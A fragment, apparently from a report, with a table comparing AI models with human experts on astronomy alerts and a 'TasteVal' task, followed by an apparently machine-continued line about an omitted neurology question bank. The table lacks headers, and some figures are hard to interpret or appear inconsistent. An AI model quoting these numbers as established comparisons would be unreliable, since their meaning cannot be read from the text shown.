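| Chen and colleagues, telescope alerts | 5 | 15 | 8 and 4.6 right | 5 of 5 raw, none significant | Claude did better on these alerts, but they are too few to rank individuals |
| *TasteVal* | 24 | One attempt at one task | Baseline is the best attempt, not the average | No significant win possible | Opus 5.5 is more efficient than the best attempts, averaged over seven tasks |

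The neurology question bank is missing from the table because Schubert and colleagues had percentages for questions and not for people.
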